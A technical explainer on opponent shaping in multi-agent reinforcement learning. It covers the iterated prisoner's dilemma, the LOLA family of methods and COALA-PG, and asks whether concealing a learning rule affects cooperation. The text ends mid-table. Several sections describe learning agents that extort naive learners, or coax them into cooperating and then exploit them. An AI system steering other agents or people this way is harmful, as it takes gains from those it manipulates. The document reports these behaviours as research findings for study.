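# Does hiding how an AI agent learns cost it cooperation with other learning agents?

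## What is opponent shaping, and what can an agent hide about its learning?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A shaping agent takes into account that the others are learning too, and chooses its behaviour partly to influence what they learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, usually shortened to LOLA. The "opponent" need not be an enemy, so "co-player" is often the better term.

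Agents with partly conflicting interests, such as cars in traffic or buyers and sellers in a negotiation, can easily learn behavior that is bad for all of them. Shaping can help them avoid this. It also lets one agent steer another for its own benefit, which gives designers a reason to hide how an agent learns. Much of the research relevant to the benefits and drawbacks of hiding this uses one small game.

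### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it with a story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward, R. If both defect, each receives the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation, T, and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff, S.

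The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting earns T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both end up with P, although both would prefer R. When the game is played once, mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Most studies add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

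In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet repeatedly, so each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. If both know which round is the last, self-interested players still defect throughout. If the end is unknown or never comes, the game has many equilibria, some of them cooperative. Researchers studying learning agents often treat the game as endless and discount rewards by a factor γ for each round of delay. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96 in the IPD, so a reward ten rounds away counts for about two thirds of an immediate one.

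The values of the four letters differ from study to study. Press and Dyson (2012) used the values most common in the older literature in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same values in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, where they trained a neural network to serve as a learning rule. A Google team used a third set in two studies of learning agents: Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, and Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*.

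| Used by | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues (LOLA) | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Press and Dyson; Lee and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Meulemans and colleagues; Weis and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An average score of 1 per round is full mutual cooperation in the bottom row but full mutual defection in the middle one. The bottom row is LOLA's scale with 2 added to every entry, so scores convert easily between those two. It is also what *The Art of War* and other work on evolution call a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b (here c = 1 and b = 2). No such conversion works for 5, 3, 1, 0, because defecting on that scale gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, while on the other two it gains 1 either way.

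### Strategies written as five numbers

A memory-one strategy looks only at what both players did in the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely: one for the opening round, then one for each of the four things that can have just happened. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, list them in this order: opening round, after mutual cooperation, after cooperating against a defector, after defecting against a cooperator, after mutual defection. In that notation:

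- always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the co-player's last move, is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0)
- win-stay-lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1)

Press and Dyson leave out the opening move, so tit-for-tat appears in their work as (1, 0, 1, 0).

Two tit-for-tat players earn R in every round, and two always-defect players earn P. Either pairing can be an equilibrium of the endless game. The two strategies differ in responsiveness, which is how much an agent's later behaviour depends on how others treat it. Tit-for-tat is as responsive as a memory-one strategy can be, while always-defect is not responsive at all.

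Press and Dyson proved that, in an indefinitely repeated game against an opponent with a fixed memory-one strategy, a player gains no advantage by remembering more than one round. For any longer-memory strategy the player might use, some memory-one strategy would produce the same scores. The proof assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed. Learning is itself a kind of long memory, since an agent's five numbers, after a thousand updates, reflect a thousand batches of experience.

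### The policy and the rule that changes it

An agent's policy at a given moment is what it would do in each situation. In the simple IPD, the policy is the five numbers, and in larger games it is usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters. The learning rule, or update rule, is the procedure that changes the policy based on experience. Tit-for-tat reacts to its opponent's last move, but it does not learn, because its five numbers never change.

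The system built by Lee and colleagues keeps the policy and the learning rule in separate networks. One network holds the policy, and the other reads the record of each match and computes how the first should change. After training, the second network stays frozen, so the agent keeps learning by a fixed rule. The distinction is less clear in other systems. Weis and colleagues trained agents that read the whole history of a game and adapt to the co-player during play without changing their parameters. Strictly speaking, that adaptation is part of the policy, but to a co-player it looks like fast learning and can be steered in the same way.

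The simplest learning rule in this literature is that of the naive learner, which improves its own payoff while treating the co-player as fixed. After each batch of play it asks which small change to its policy would have raised its expected return against the co-player's present policy, and then takes a small step in that direction:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂) / ∂θ₁

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, V₁ is the first agent's expected discounted return when the two policies interact, and δ is the learning rate, or step size. The formula treats θ₂ as fixed, even though it is about to change too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls this ordinary way of training myopic.

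On LOLA's payoff scale, an agent's own cooperation always lowers its payoff by 1, and its co-player's cooperation always raises it by 2. If the co-player looks only at the agent's last move, its responsiveness r is the probability that it cooperates after the agent cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after the agent defects. One more act of cooperation loses the agent 1 now and gains it an expected 2γr in the next round, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.96, cooperating benefits the agent only if r is above roughly 0.52.

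Random policies are on average not responsive at all, and few are responsive enough for the other agent to do better by cooperating. So two naive learners that start from random policies usually both do better by defecting, and both update towards it. Each update also tends to make the agent less responsive, which removes whatever reason the other had to cooperate. Once both always defect, neither can gain from any small change, so they stay there.

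Experimental results match the arithmetic. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, where constant mutual defection gives −2. These agents computed their gradients exactly, so noisy estimates cannot explain the result. Meulemans and colleagues trace such failures to two general problems. Each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents keep learning, and in a game with many equilibria, nothing guides independent learners to a good one.

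Naive gradient learners commonly end up in mutual defection in the standard game, but other learners that ignore each other's learning do not always do so. In Q-learning, another standard method that ignores the co-player's learning, the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners can converge to the cooperative Pavlov strategy. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports 1,000 simulation runs for each setting of the payoffs. Q-learners settled on defection only when the gains from cooperating were low, and moved in irregular cycles between cooperation and defection when the gains were high.

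### Steering what another agent learns

Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour to steer how a co-player's policy changes. For example, in the arithmetic above, r equals 1 against tit-for-tat, so a naive learner gives up 1 and gets back 1.92 each time it cooperates. The learner follows its own gradient and tends to drift towards cooperation. A player that sticks to tit-for-tat therefore shapes a naive learner without learning anything itself or knowing the learner's formula. It relies only on the learner moving towards higher payoffs.

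Learning-aware agents do this on purpose. LOLA adds a term to the naive step to account for how the agent's own policy affects the co-player's next step. A later method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), treats each episode of play as a single move in a larger game and learns by trial and error which moves shift the co-player's behavior in its favor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that such techniques can lead a co-player to cooperation that benefits both, but can also produce extortion, in which cooperating remains the co-player's best reply while the shaper keeps the larger share of the gains.

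### What there is to hide

Shapers differ in what they must know about a co-player. Lee and colleagues say that earlier methods needed to see some combination of the co-player's parameters, policy, rewards and learning rule. Timing and identity also belong on this list, and an agent can conceal any of the items on it.

- Its current policy parameters. The basic version of LOLA reads them directly. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates them from the co-player's actions, and noted that nobody can recover the exact parameters of a neural network this way, because many different settings of the weights produce identical behaviour.
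- The form of its update. LOLA assumes that the co-player takes a naive gradient step. When two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other, since neither is naive.
- Its learning rate and timing. The shaping term in LOLA is proportional to the co-player's step size, so an agent that guesses twice the true value overestimates its influence twofold. Timing can differ widely too. In the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues naive agents update after every batch of episodes, and learning-aware agents only after a long series of batches.
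- Its payoffs. A naive learner climbs the slope of its own expected return, and a shaper that does not know what the learner wants cannot compute that slope. In the symmetric IPD there is little to hide, as both players have the same payoffs. In a negotiation, the lowest price a seller would accept is exactly this kind of secret.
- Its identity or type. The agents of Weis and colleagues spent half their games against other learners and half against fixed memory-one strategies, with no label to tell them which. They learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers supplied the labels, the agents ended in mutual defection, apparently because they no longer had any need to work out who they were facing and adapt.

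In the last example, withholding information helped cooperation. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of hiding identity, because the "label" for fixed opponents was their full set of cooperation probabilities, which revealed their policy parameters along with their type.

This secrecy is never complete, because co-players still see the agent's actions. From here on, a concealed rule is one that co-players cannot inspect, although they can watch the agent play, and a legible rule is one that they can inspect or predict accurately. Co-players can estimate the agent's policy from its actions, and about a hundred visits to a situation are enough to estimate the probability of cooperation there to within ten percentage points. They learn nothing about situations that never come up, so two agents locked in mutual defection learn little about how the other would respond to cooperation.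 The learning rule takes longer to infer, because an observer has to estimate the policy at several points in time and then work out what turned each version into the next, while its own play affects the result.

### Hiding a rule and drawing one at random

Hiding a fixed rule tends to protect an agent only for a while, because a patient co-player can collect evidence about the rule until it can predict what the agent will do. The protection depends on how much play this takes and whether the co-player can still profit afterwards.

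Randomizing the rule is different from keeping it secret, and a designer can do either without the other. To randomize, the designer specifies a set of rules, or a range of learning rates, and the agent draws from it at random. If the agent draws only once, at the start, the co-player can still discover the one fixed rule. If it draws again before every update, the co-player can learn the odds from past observation but not the next draw, so the next update would remain uncertain even if the designer published the odds.

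Random actions do not necessarily hide how an agent learns. If a policy cooperates 70 percent of the time after a defection, its action in any one round is unpredictable, but an opponent may still fully understand both the policy and the rule that updates it. Most practical learners also have some unintended randomness in their updates, because they estimate their gradients from a limited sample of games.

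Designers deciding whether to hide an agent's learning rule face a tradeoff whose size has to be measured. Co-players that can foresee how good treatment will change the agent have a reason to treat it well, which may enable reciprocity. But they may also exploit the agent, because they can foresee how little it will settle for. A fair test would keep the learning rule the same, vary only what co-players can see of it, and record both how often they reach mutual cooperation and how they divide the gains. It would also have to distinguish whether co-players need to see the rule itself or only that the agent responds to how it is treated. Tit-for-tat makes this responsiveness clear within a few rounds, and an agent with a concealed rule can show it just as well.

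## How do two learning-aware agents arrive at cooperation?

A naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma drifts towards defection because its gradient leaves out how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues released in September 2017, adds that effect to the gradient. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learn tit-for-tat, which surprised researchers at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way*. A good explanation came seven years later, when Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents first learn to extort, and that two extortioners who meet push each other into cooperating.

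### The LOLA update, step by step

As before, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected returns. A LOLA agent begins by predicting what its co-player will do next. It assumes that the co-player is a naive learner with step size η, so the predicted change is

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂) / ∂θ₂

The LOLA agent evaluates its own policy as if the co-player had already taken this step, so it tries to increase

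V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

This is the one-step look-ahead. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion (which replaces a curve by its tangent) splits the expression into two parts:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂) / ∂θ₂

The agent now differentiates this with respect to its own parameters, θ₁. The part before the plus sign gives the ordinary naive gradient. The part after it is a product in which both factors depend on θ₁, so the product rule gives a sum:

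η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The term containing ∂²V₁ takes the co-player's step as given and adapts to where it will land. The term containing ∂²V₂ is the shaping term. It measures how the co-player's step itself would change if agent 1 changed its policy. Foerster and colleagues dropped the adapting term because they wanted the method to concentrate on shaping, and left its effects for later work. The LOLA update is what remains:

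θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ ]

(When the policies have several parameters, the products are vector and matrix products.)

The shaping term is a product of three factors. The step size η sets how far the co-player moves in each update. The derivative ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains if the co-player's policy changes. The cross-derivative ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1's policy changes the gradient that the co-player follows to increase its own return. If any of these is zero, the LOLA agent behaves exactly like a naive learner. An agent that assumes its co-player has stopped learning (η = 0) therefore has no reason to shape it.

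### An illustration in the donation game

A small calculation shows how the terms compete. It is an illustration and not an experiment. In a donation game, let cooperation cost the cooperator c = 1 and give the other player b = 3. Suppose that each player's long-run frequency of cooperation, x, depends partly on the other's:

x₁ = q₁ + r₁ · x₂
x₂ = q₂ + r₂ · x₁

A player's baseline cooperation is q and its reciprocity is r. Player 1's average payoff is V₁ = b·x₂ − c·x₁, and player 2's is V₂ = b·x₁ − c·x₂. In this example, q₁, q₂, r₁ and r₂ all start at 0.2, so both players cooperate a quarter of the time. If player 2 learns only its baseline, q₂, should player 1 become more reciprocal?

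The naive gradient on r₁ is

∂V₁/∂r₁ = (b·r₂ − c) · x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂) ≈ −0.104

It is negative because player 2 returns only a fifth of any extra cooperation, so player 1 gives up one unit for each additional act of cooperation and gets back 0.6. A naive learner would therefore become less reciprocal.

Player 2 is in the same position. Its gradient on q₂ is (b·r₁ − c) / (1 − r₁r₂) ≈ −0.417, so it is about to cooperate less. But this slope depends on r₁, and player 1 can raise it by reciprocating more. The rate at which it rises is (b − c·r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)² ≈ 3.04. Each unit of q₂ is worth (b − c·r₁) / (1 − r₁r₂) ≈ 2.92 to player 1. Multiplying these by η gives the shaping term:

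η · (b − c·r₁)(b − c·r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)³ ≈ 8.86η

Player 1's full gradient is then about −0.104 + 8.86η, which is positive only if η is above roughly 0.012. (The term that LOLA drops would add just 0.18η here.)

The η in this formula is player 1's estimate of player 2's learning rate, which may be wrong. If the true rate is 0.02 and player 1 assumes 0.01, player 1's reciprocity shrinks, when the correct rate would have made it grow. Concealing a learning rate can therefore reduce cooperation when co-players underestimate it. If player 1 overestimates the rate, it keeps reciprocating with a co-player that hardly learns.

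The threshold also falls when there is less cooperation to reciprocate. Player 1's loss from reciprocating is proportional to x₂, since it only has to return the cooperation it receives, while the shaping term does not contain x₂. If both baselines fall to 0.02, the naive gradient shrinks to about −0.010 and the threshold falls to about 0.0012.

The naive gradient also changes sign when r₂ passes c/b, which is one third here. Until then, only the shaping term favours reciprocity. The players don't need shaping beyond that point, because cooperation has a net benefit and even a naive learner would reciprocate more.

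### What LOLA agents learn

Foerster and colleagues compared pairs of LOLA agents with pairs of naive learners over 50 training runs of the IPD, where mutual cooperation earns −1 per round and mutual defection −2. The agents computed their gradients exactly in one version and estimated them from batches of 4,000 games in the other.

| Pair | Tit-for-tat | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
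| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.14 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 0.19 |
| Naive, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 | 0.34 |

The tit-for-tat percentages are harder to interpret than the rewards. If a fifth of the naive pairs had really cooperated through tit-for-tat while the others defected, their average reward would have been about −1.8. The naive learners' percentage probably reflects a partial resemblance between always-defect and tit-for-tat, since both respond to a defection by defecting. With exact gradients, LOLA closed nearly all of the reward gap between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Noisy gradients made it less reliable but didn't change the overall result.

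LOLA also had the highest average return in an IPD round-robin tournament against several older learning algorithms, including two kinds of Q-learner. In the Coin Game, two agents on a small grid collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took whatever coins they could reach, while about 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, or about 60 percent when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

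These results alone do not establish that shaping is responsible, since a LOLA agent also differs from a naive one in looking ahead at all. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) tested an older method, LookAhead, in which each agent predicts the co-player's next step and adapts to it, but treats that step as something it cannot influence. LookAhead includes the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped and omits the shaping term. In the IPD, LookAhead agents mostly defected, as naive learners do. Predicting the other agent's learning is therefore not enough, and the agent must also consider that its own behaviour can alter what the other learns.

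### A wrong model that works

Two LOLA agents cooperate even though each wrongly takes the other for a naive learner. An obvious improvement is a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its co-player uses ordinary LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tried it in the IPD with exact gradients:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
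| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Second-order LOLA | Naive | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

They did not report a pairing of two second-order agents.

A naive learner in this table gains by switching to LOLA against either type of co-player. The switch raises its reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against another naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. When a LOLA agent meets a naive learner, the LOLA agent gains more, but the naive learner still does far better than it would against another naive learner.

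Against a LOLA agent, switching from LOLA to the second-order version brings no advantage. The second-order agent has the correct model of its co-player but gets a reward of −1.17, while an ordinary LOLA agent with the wrong model gets −1.04. The co-player's reward also falls, to −1.14. The table has no error bars, and the difference between −1.17 and −1.14 is too small to mean much. The drop from −1.04 is larger, but it could still be partly noise, since rewards for LOLA pairs had a standard deviation of 0.19 in the main experiment.

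The donation game suggests why the wrong model may do little harm. Long-run cooperation in that game is linear in the two players' baselines, so if each player's shaping term considers only the other's baseline, the term has no effect on the player's own baseline. A LOLA player 2 would therefore change q₂ exactly as a naive player 2 would, and player 1 would predict q₂ correctly. But player 1 would miss that player 2 is also adjusting its reciprocity. When both assume a high enough η, r₂ is rising, so player 1 underestimates how much its cooperation will soon benefit it. This error does not lead it away from cooperation. The full IPD is not linear in this way, so the argument is only suggestive.

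### Two attempts at repair

In other games LOLA's assumption does real damage. Letcher and colleagues built an example around a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions and choose how hard to pedal, x and y. Their losses, which they want to make small, are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Each rider would like to pedal forwards, but they face opposite ways, so their effort is wasted if both do. Naive gradient learners settle wherever x + y = 1, where the two losses sum to zero. LOLA agents cannot stay at those points, because each pushes harder, expecting the other to give way. They settle at a higher total effort instead. With a learning rate of 0.1, x + y is 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9 rather than zero. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

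Their remedy is Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which adds the shaping term, multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1, to the LookAhead step. When full shaping would oppose the LookAhead step too strongly, SOS lowers p until the combined step points in broadly the same direction as the LookAhead step. It also lowers p near any point where the agents' naive gradients vanish, so that shaping doesn't push them away from it. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to stable points of this kind when it starts near one and the learning rate is small enough. SOS agents reached an average loss of zero in the tandem game and learned tit-for-tat in the IPD about as often as LOLA agents.

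The proof concerns stability and does not guarantee cooperation, because learning can settle at a point that is poor for everyone. To avoid getting stuck at such points, Letcher and colleagues kept the zone in which shaping fades out small. SOS agents also still wrongly assume that the other agents are naive learners.

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, addressed this assumption directly. Continuing the series that begins with naive learning, LOLA and second-order LOLA works if the updates converge as the order rises, because two agents at the limit then predict each other correctly. But the updates do not always converge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, the predicted step roughly doubles with each order. Their method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), instead trains a pair of neural networks to produce the two agents' updates directly, and penalizes any difference between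 each network's output and the best LOLA-style response to the other's.

In the IPD, the result depended on the learning rate, which in these experiments was also the rate each agent assumed for the other. At 0.03, every method tested defected. At 1.0, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat with close to the best possible total payoff, while higher-order LOLA diverged. This dependence on the rate fits the donation game, where shaping changes the outcome only if the assumed η is large enough. COLA's models of the other agent were only approximately correct, with a larger remaining mismatch in the IPD than in the other games.

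COLA had a clearer advantage in a game about dividing ten dollars. One player proposes either an even split or eight dollars for itself, and the other can reject an uneven offer, which leaves both with nothing. At a high learning rate, only COLA consistently reached the even split. But COLA did not solve the problem in the tandem game. Willi and colleagues proved that agents with perfectly consistent models can still overshoot the resting points there, which contradicted the earlier suspicion that LOLA's wrong model caused the arrogance.

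So, at least in the IPD, whether agents cooperate or defect does not depend on how accurately they model the co-player's learning rule. LOLA agents that assume the wrong rule reach tit-for-tat, and COLA agents that assume a roughly correct one reach a similar but noisier strategy. Both expect the co-player to respond to their behavior strongly enough to be worth influencing.

LOLA is also fragile to how a policy represents behaviour internally. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gave two neural networks different weights but identical behaviour, and one LOLA update turned them into clearly different policies. LOLA agents that stored their policies as five numbers learned tit-for-tat, but agents with neural networks often ended in mutual defection when the gains from cooperation were modest. Rewriting the five numbers in different coordinates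 stopped LOLA from finding tit-for-tat in any of 20 runs, even though every strategy was still available.

Zhao and colleagues' version, proximal LOLA (POLA), penalizes changes in a policy's behavior rather than in its parameters. POLA agents learned tit-for-tat with both kinds of policy. They misjudge each other's updates just as LOLA agents do, so a better model of the co-player does not explain why POLA is more reliable. Some of LOLA's failures are therefore technical weaknesses of that one method and should not count as evidence about shaping in general.

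### Extortion that turns into cooperation

The derivation explains why a LOLA agent would push its co-player to cooperate more, but not why it would cooperate fully in return rather than just enough to keep the co-player cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues showed that learning-aware agents cooperate only that much against a naive learner.

In their version of the IPD, b = 2 and c = 1. Each learning-aware agent maximized its total reward over a series of games during which its naive co-player kept learning. The agent developed a policy that forced the learner into lopsided cooperation, even when the agent began by always defecting. These policies closely matched the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson had derived mathematically.

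For example, one extortioner from that family cooperates with probability 5/7 after its co-player has cooperated, and never after the co-player has defected. A learner facing it gives up 1 each time it cooperates and gets back 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43, on average, so the learner's gradient leads towards full cooperation. Once it cooperates fully, the learner earns 3/7 per round and the extortioner 9/7, three times as much.

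When two of these extortioners meet, they do badly at first, because once both have defected neither ever cooperates again. But each faces a co-player that returns cooperation often enough to make it worthwhile. Every successful extortioner does this, since otherwise the naive learner would not have cooperated. In the donation game, this means both players' reciprocity is already above c/b, so the plain gradient favours cooperation for both. Each cooperates more, as its victims did, and this increases the other's incentive to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against naive learners until the agents became extortioners, then trained them against each other, and the extortion turned into cooperation.

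In this account, agents therefore learn to exploit others on the way to cooperating. An agent that has learned to extort has also learned to reward cooperation and punish defection, which an always-defect agent never does. It has no reason to be generous until it faces a co-player that is harder to extort.

### Why the pool has to be mixed

To test whether the sequence could happen without a researcher switching opponents halfway, Meulemans and colleagues trained naive learners and learning-aware agents in the same pool. Playing naive learners led the learning-aware agents to shift from defection towards extortion, and playing each other led them to shift from extortion towards cooperation. The learning-aware agents ended up cooperating with each other.

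Always-defect was no longer an equilibrium in the mixed pool. An agent that always defects can immediately improve its results in only one way, by sometimes cooperating after it has defected against a cooperator. This rewards naive learners for cooperating. Agents that began with only about a 1 percent chance of cooperating in any situation learned this quickly, and later learned to cooperate on the first move too. Strict tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy got naive learners to cooperate sooner. The agents that drifted away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

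In pools that contained only learning-aware agents, by contrast, the agents stayed in mutual defection. Because they update so rarely, none of them changes its policy while the others are observing it. An agent therefore never sees good treatment make a co-player more cooperative, so it cannot learn to shape its co-players' behavior.

The finding seems to conflict with the original result, since two LOLA agents cooperate with no naive learner present. Meulemans and colleagues argue that each LOLA update simulates a naive learner responding to the agent, which provides the incentive to shape. The simulated learner starts from the real co-player's current parameters. If it takes only one or two learning steps, it still behaves much like the real co-player, so the update also accounts for playing against another shaper.

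If this explanation is right, only the incentive to extort should remain when the simulated learner takes many steps, because it then moves far away from the real co-player. Meulemans and colleagues tested this with up to 20 simulated steps, using LOLA-DiCE, an improved version of LOLA that keeps the term Foerster and colleagues had dropped. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but pairs that looked many steps ahead earned little. To check whether the low-scoring pairs had simply learned to defect, the researchers took a finished policy from the 20-step version and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation, so the low scores came from two extortioners each holding out for the larger share.

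Agents that looked many steps ahead cooperated better when their update also included the plain gradient against the real co-player. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the added gradient restores what the long simulation had removed.

COLA's results showed that agents defect when they expect too little learning from each other, and these results show that agents may try to extort each other and fail when they expect a great deal. The results have no common scale, because expected learning is measured by the size of a step in one set of experiments and by the number of steps in the other. Still, they suggest that LOLA produces cooperation only within a range of assumptions about how much the co-player will learn.

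### Cooperation without labels

All of this relied on exact gradients, which require the co-player's parameters. Meulemans and colleagues then developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), which learns from experience alone. A COALA-PG agent is a recurrent neural network whose memory spans many games in a row, so its observations include the effects of a co-player's learning. It has no access to the co-player's parameters or learning rule.

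COALA-PG accounts for the fact that practical learners update on many games at once. If a naive learner averages over 16 parallel games, the agent's actions in one game shift the learner's next policy by only about a sixteenth as much as they would if it were the only game, but the shifted policy then plays in all 16. COALA-PG therefore divides the reward from the rest of the current game by 16 and averages later rewards over all the games. M-FOS, the earlier model-free method, leaves out the division, so immediate reward outweighs the benefit of shaping. With the same network and the same mixed pool, agents trained by COALA-PG cooperated, while those trained by the M-FOS rule all ended up defecting. The M-FOS rule had produced cooperation in the simple IPD with exact returns, so the failure came from how it weights rewards, not from shaping itself.

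In the mixed-pool experiment, 75 percent of each agent's training opponents were naive learners and the rest were other learning-aware agents. Each agent had to infer which kind it was facing from the history of play, over 20 successive games of ten rounds each. The COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. In a separate experiment where they met only naive learners, the agents coaxed the learner into cooperating early in the series and exploited it towards the end. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from the mixed pool, the remaining agents again failed to cooperate.

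Hiding identities and learning rules did not prevent cooperation here. But the naive learners all used the same standard algorithm, and the agents met them thousands of times in training, so the agents were familiar with the rule without being told it. The experiment is weaker evidence about co-players whose way of learning is new to the agent.

Meulemans and colleagues also trained COALA-PG agents together with M-FOS agents, again with naive learners in the pool. The COALA-PG and M-FOS agents both earned about 0.85 per round, where full cooperation gives 1. M-FOS agents that met only naive learners and each other ended in mutual defection. So one side's ability to shape was enough to bring both close to full cooperation.

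The pattern also appeared in a more complex game, a small version of CleanUp. Two agents pick apples, which grow only if someone spends time cleaning a polluted river, and each can temporarily freeze the other. COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed pool shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by the older methods, froze each other less often, and earned more. They left most of the cleaning to naive partners, but those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew. Weis and colleagues later found that agents that adapt within a single game also move from extortion to cooperation.

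Meulemans and colleagues decided not to test COALA-PG against LOLA because the match would have been uneven. A LOLA agent learns on the same timescale as a naive learner, so a COALA-PG agent could observe one LOLA agent after another learn from start to finish, while a LOLA agent would never observe the COALA-PG agent update. The researchers expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA just as it extorts naive learners.

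## How are learners exploited, and how much of that does concealment prevent?

An agent can exploit a learner by committing to one fixed strategy and waiting for the learner to adapt, or by tracking the learner's progress and changing its own play at the right moments. LOLA relies on tracking, since its shaping term depends on how fast the co-player learns. Agents that coax a naive learner into cooperating and then exploit it towards the end of a series of games also rely on tracking. This method requires some knowledge of the learning rule, which a designer can try to conceal. Committing to a fixed strategy requires much less knowledge, and in the prisoner's dilemma it can be enough to win most of the gains from cooperation.

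### Extortion with a fixed strategy

Press and Dyson discovered a family of memory-one strategies that let one player, X, force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player, Y, does. They called them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof where a determinant becomes zero. For the extortionate ones the relation is

s_X − P = χ · (s_Y − P)

Here s_X and s_Y are average scores per round over a long game, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X's gain over mutual defection is three times Y's.

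The proof by determinants is hard to picture, but a simple accounting argument gives the same result. In a long game, X stops cooperating about as often as it starts again, so the changes in its probability of cooperating must average out to zero. After a round in which X cooperated, the change is its new probability of cooperating minus 1. After a round in which X defected, the change is just the new probability. X can make each of these changes proportional to

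(X's payoff − P) − χ · (Y's payoff − P)

for the round just played. Since the changes average zero, this quantity also averages zero, and that is the relation above.

The table builds such a strategy for the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and χ = 3.

| Last round | X's payoff − 1 | Y's payoff − 1 | First minus 3 × second | Divided by 26 | X cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
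| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by 26 scales the numbers so that they give valid probabilities. Any divisor of at least 13 would work and leave the relation between the scores unchanged.

If Y always cooperates, X defects after mutual cooperation with probability 2/13 and returns to cooperating after each defection with probability 7/26. In the long run, X therefore cooperates in 7/11 of rounds and defects in 4/11. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 per round. Y earns 3 when X cooperates and nothing when X defects, so it averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Under mutual cooperation, each would average 3.

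### Why the learner gives in

Y does badly in this match, but it would do even worse by cooperating less. If Y cooperates with the same probability in every round, the scores are:

| Y cooperates | Y's score | X's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% of the time | 1.28 | 1.83 |
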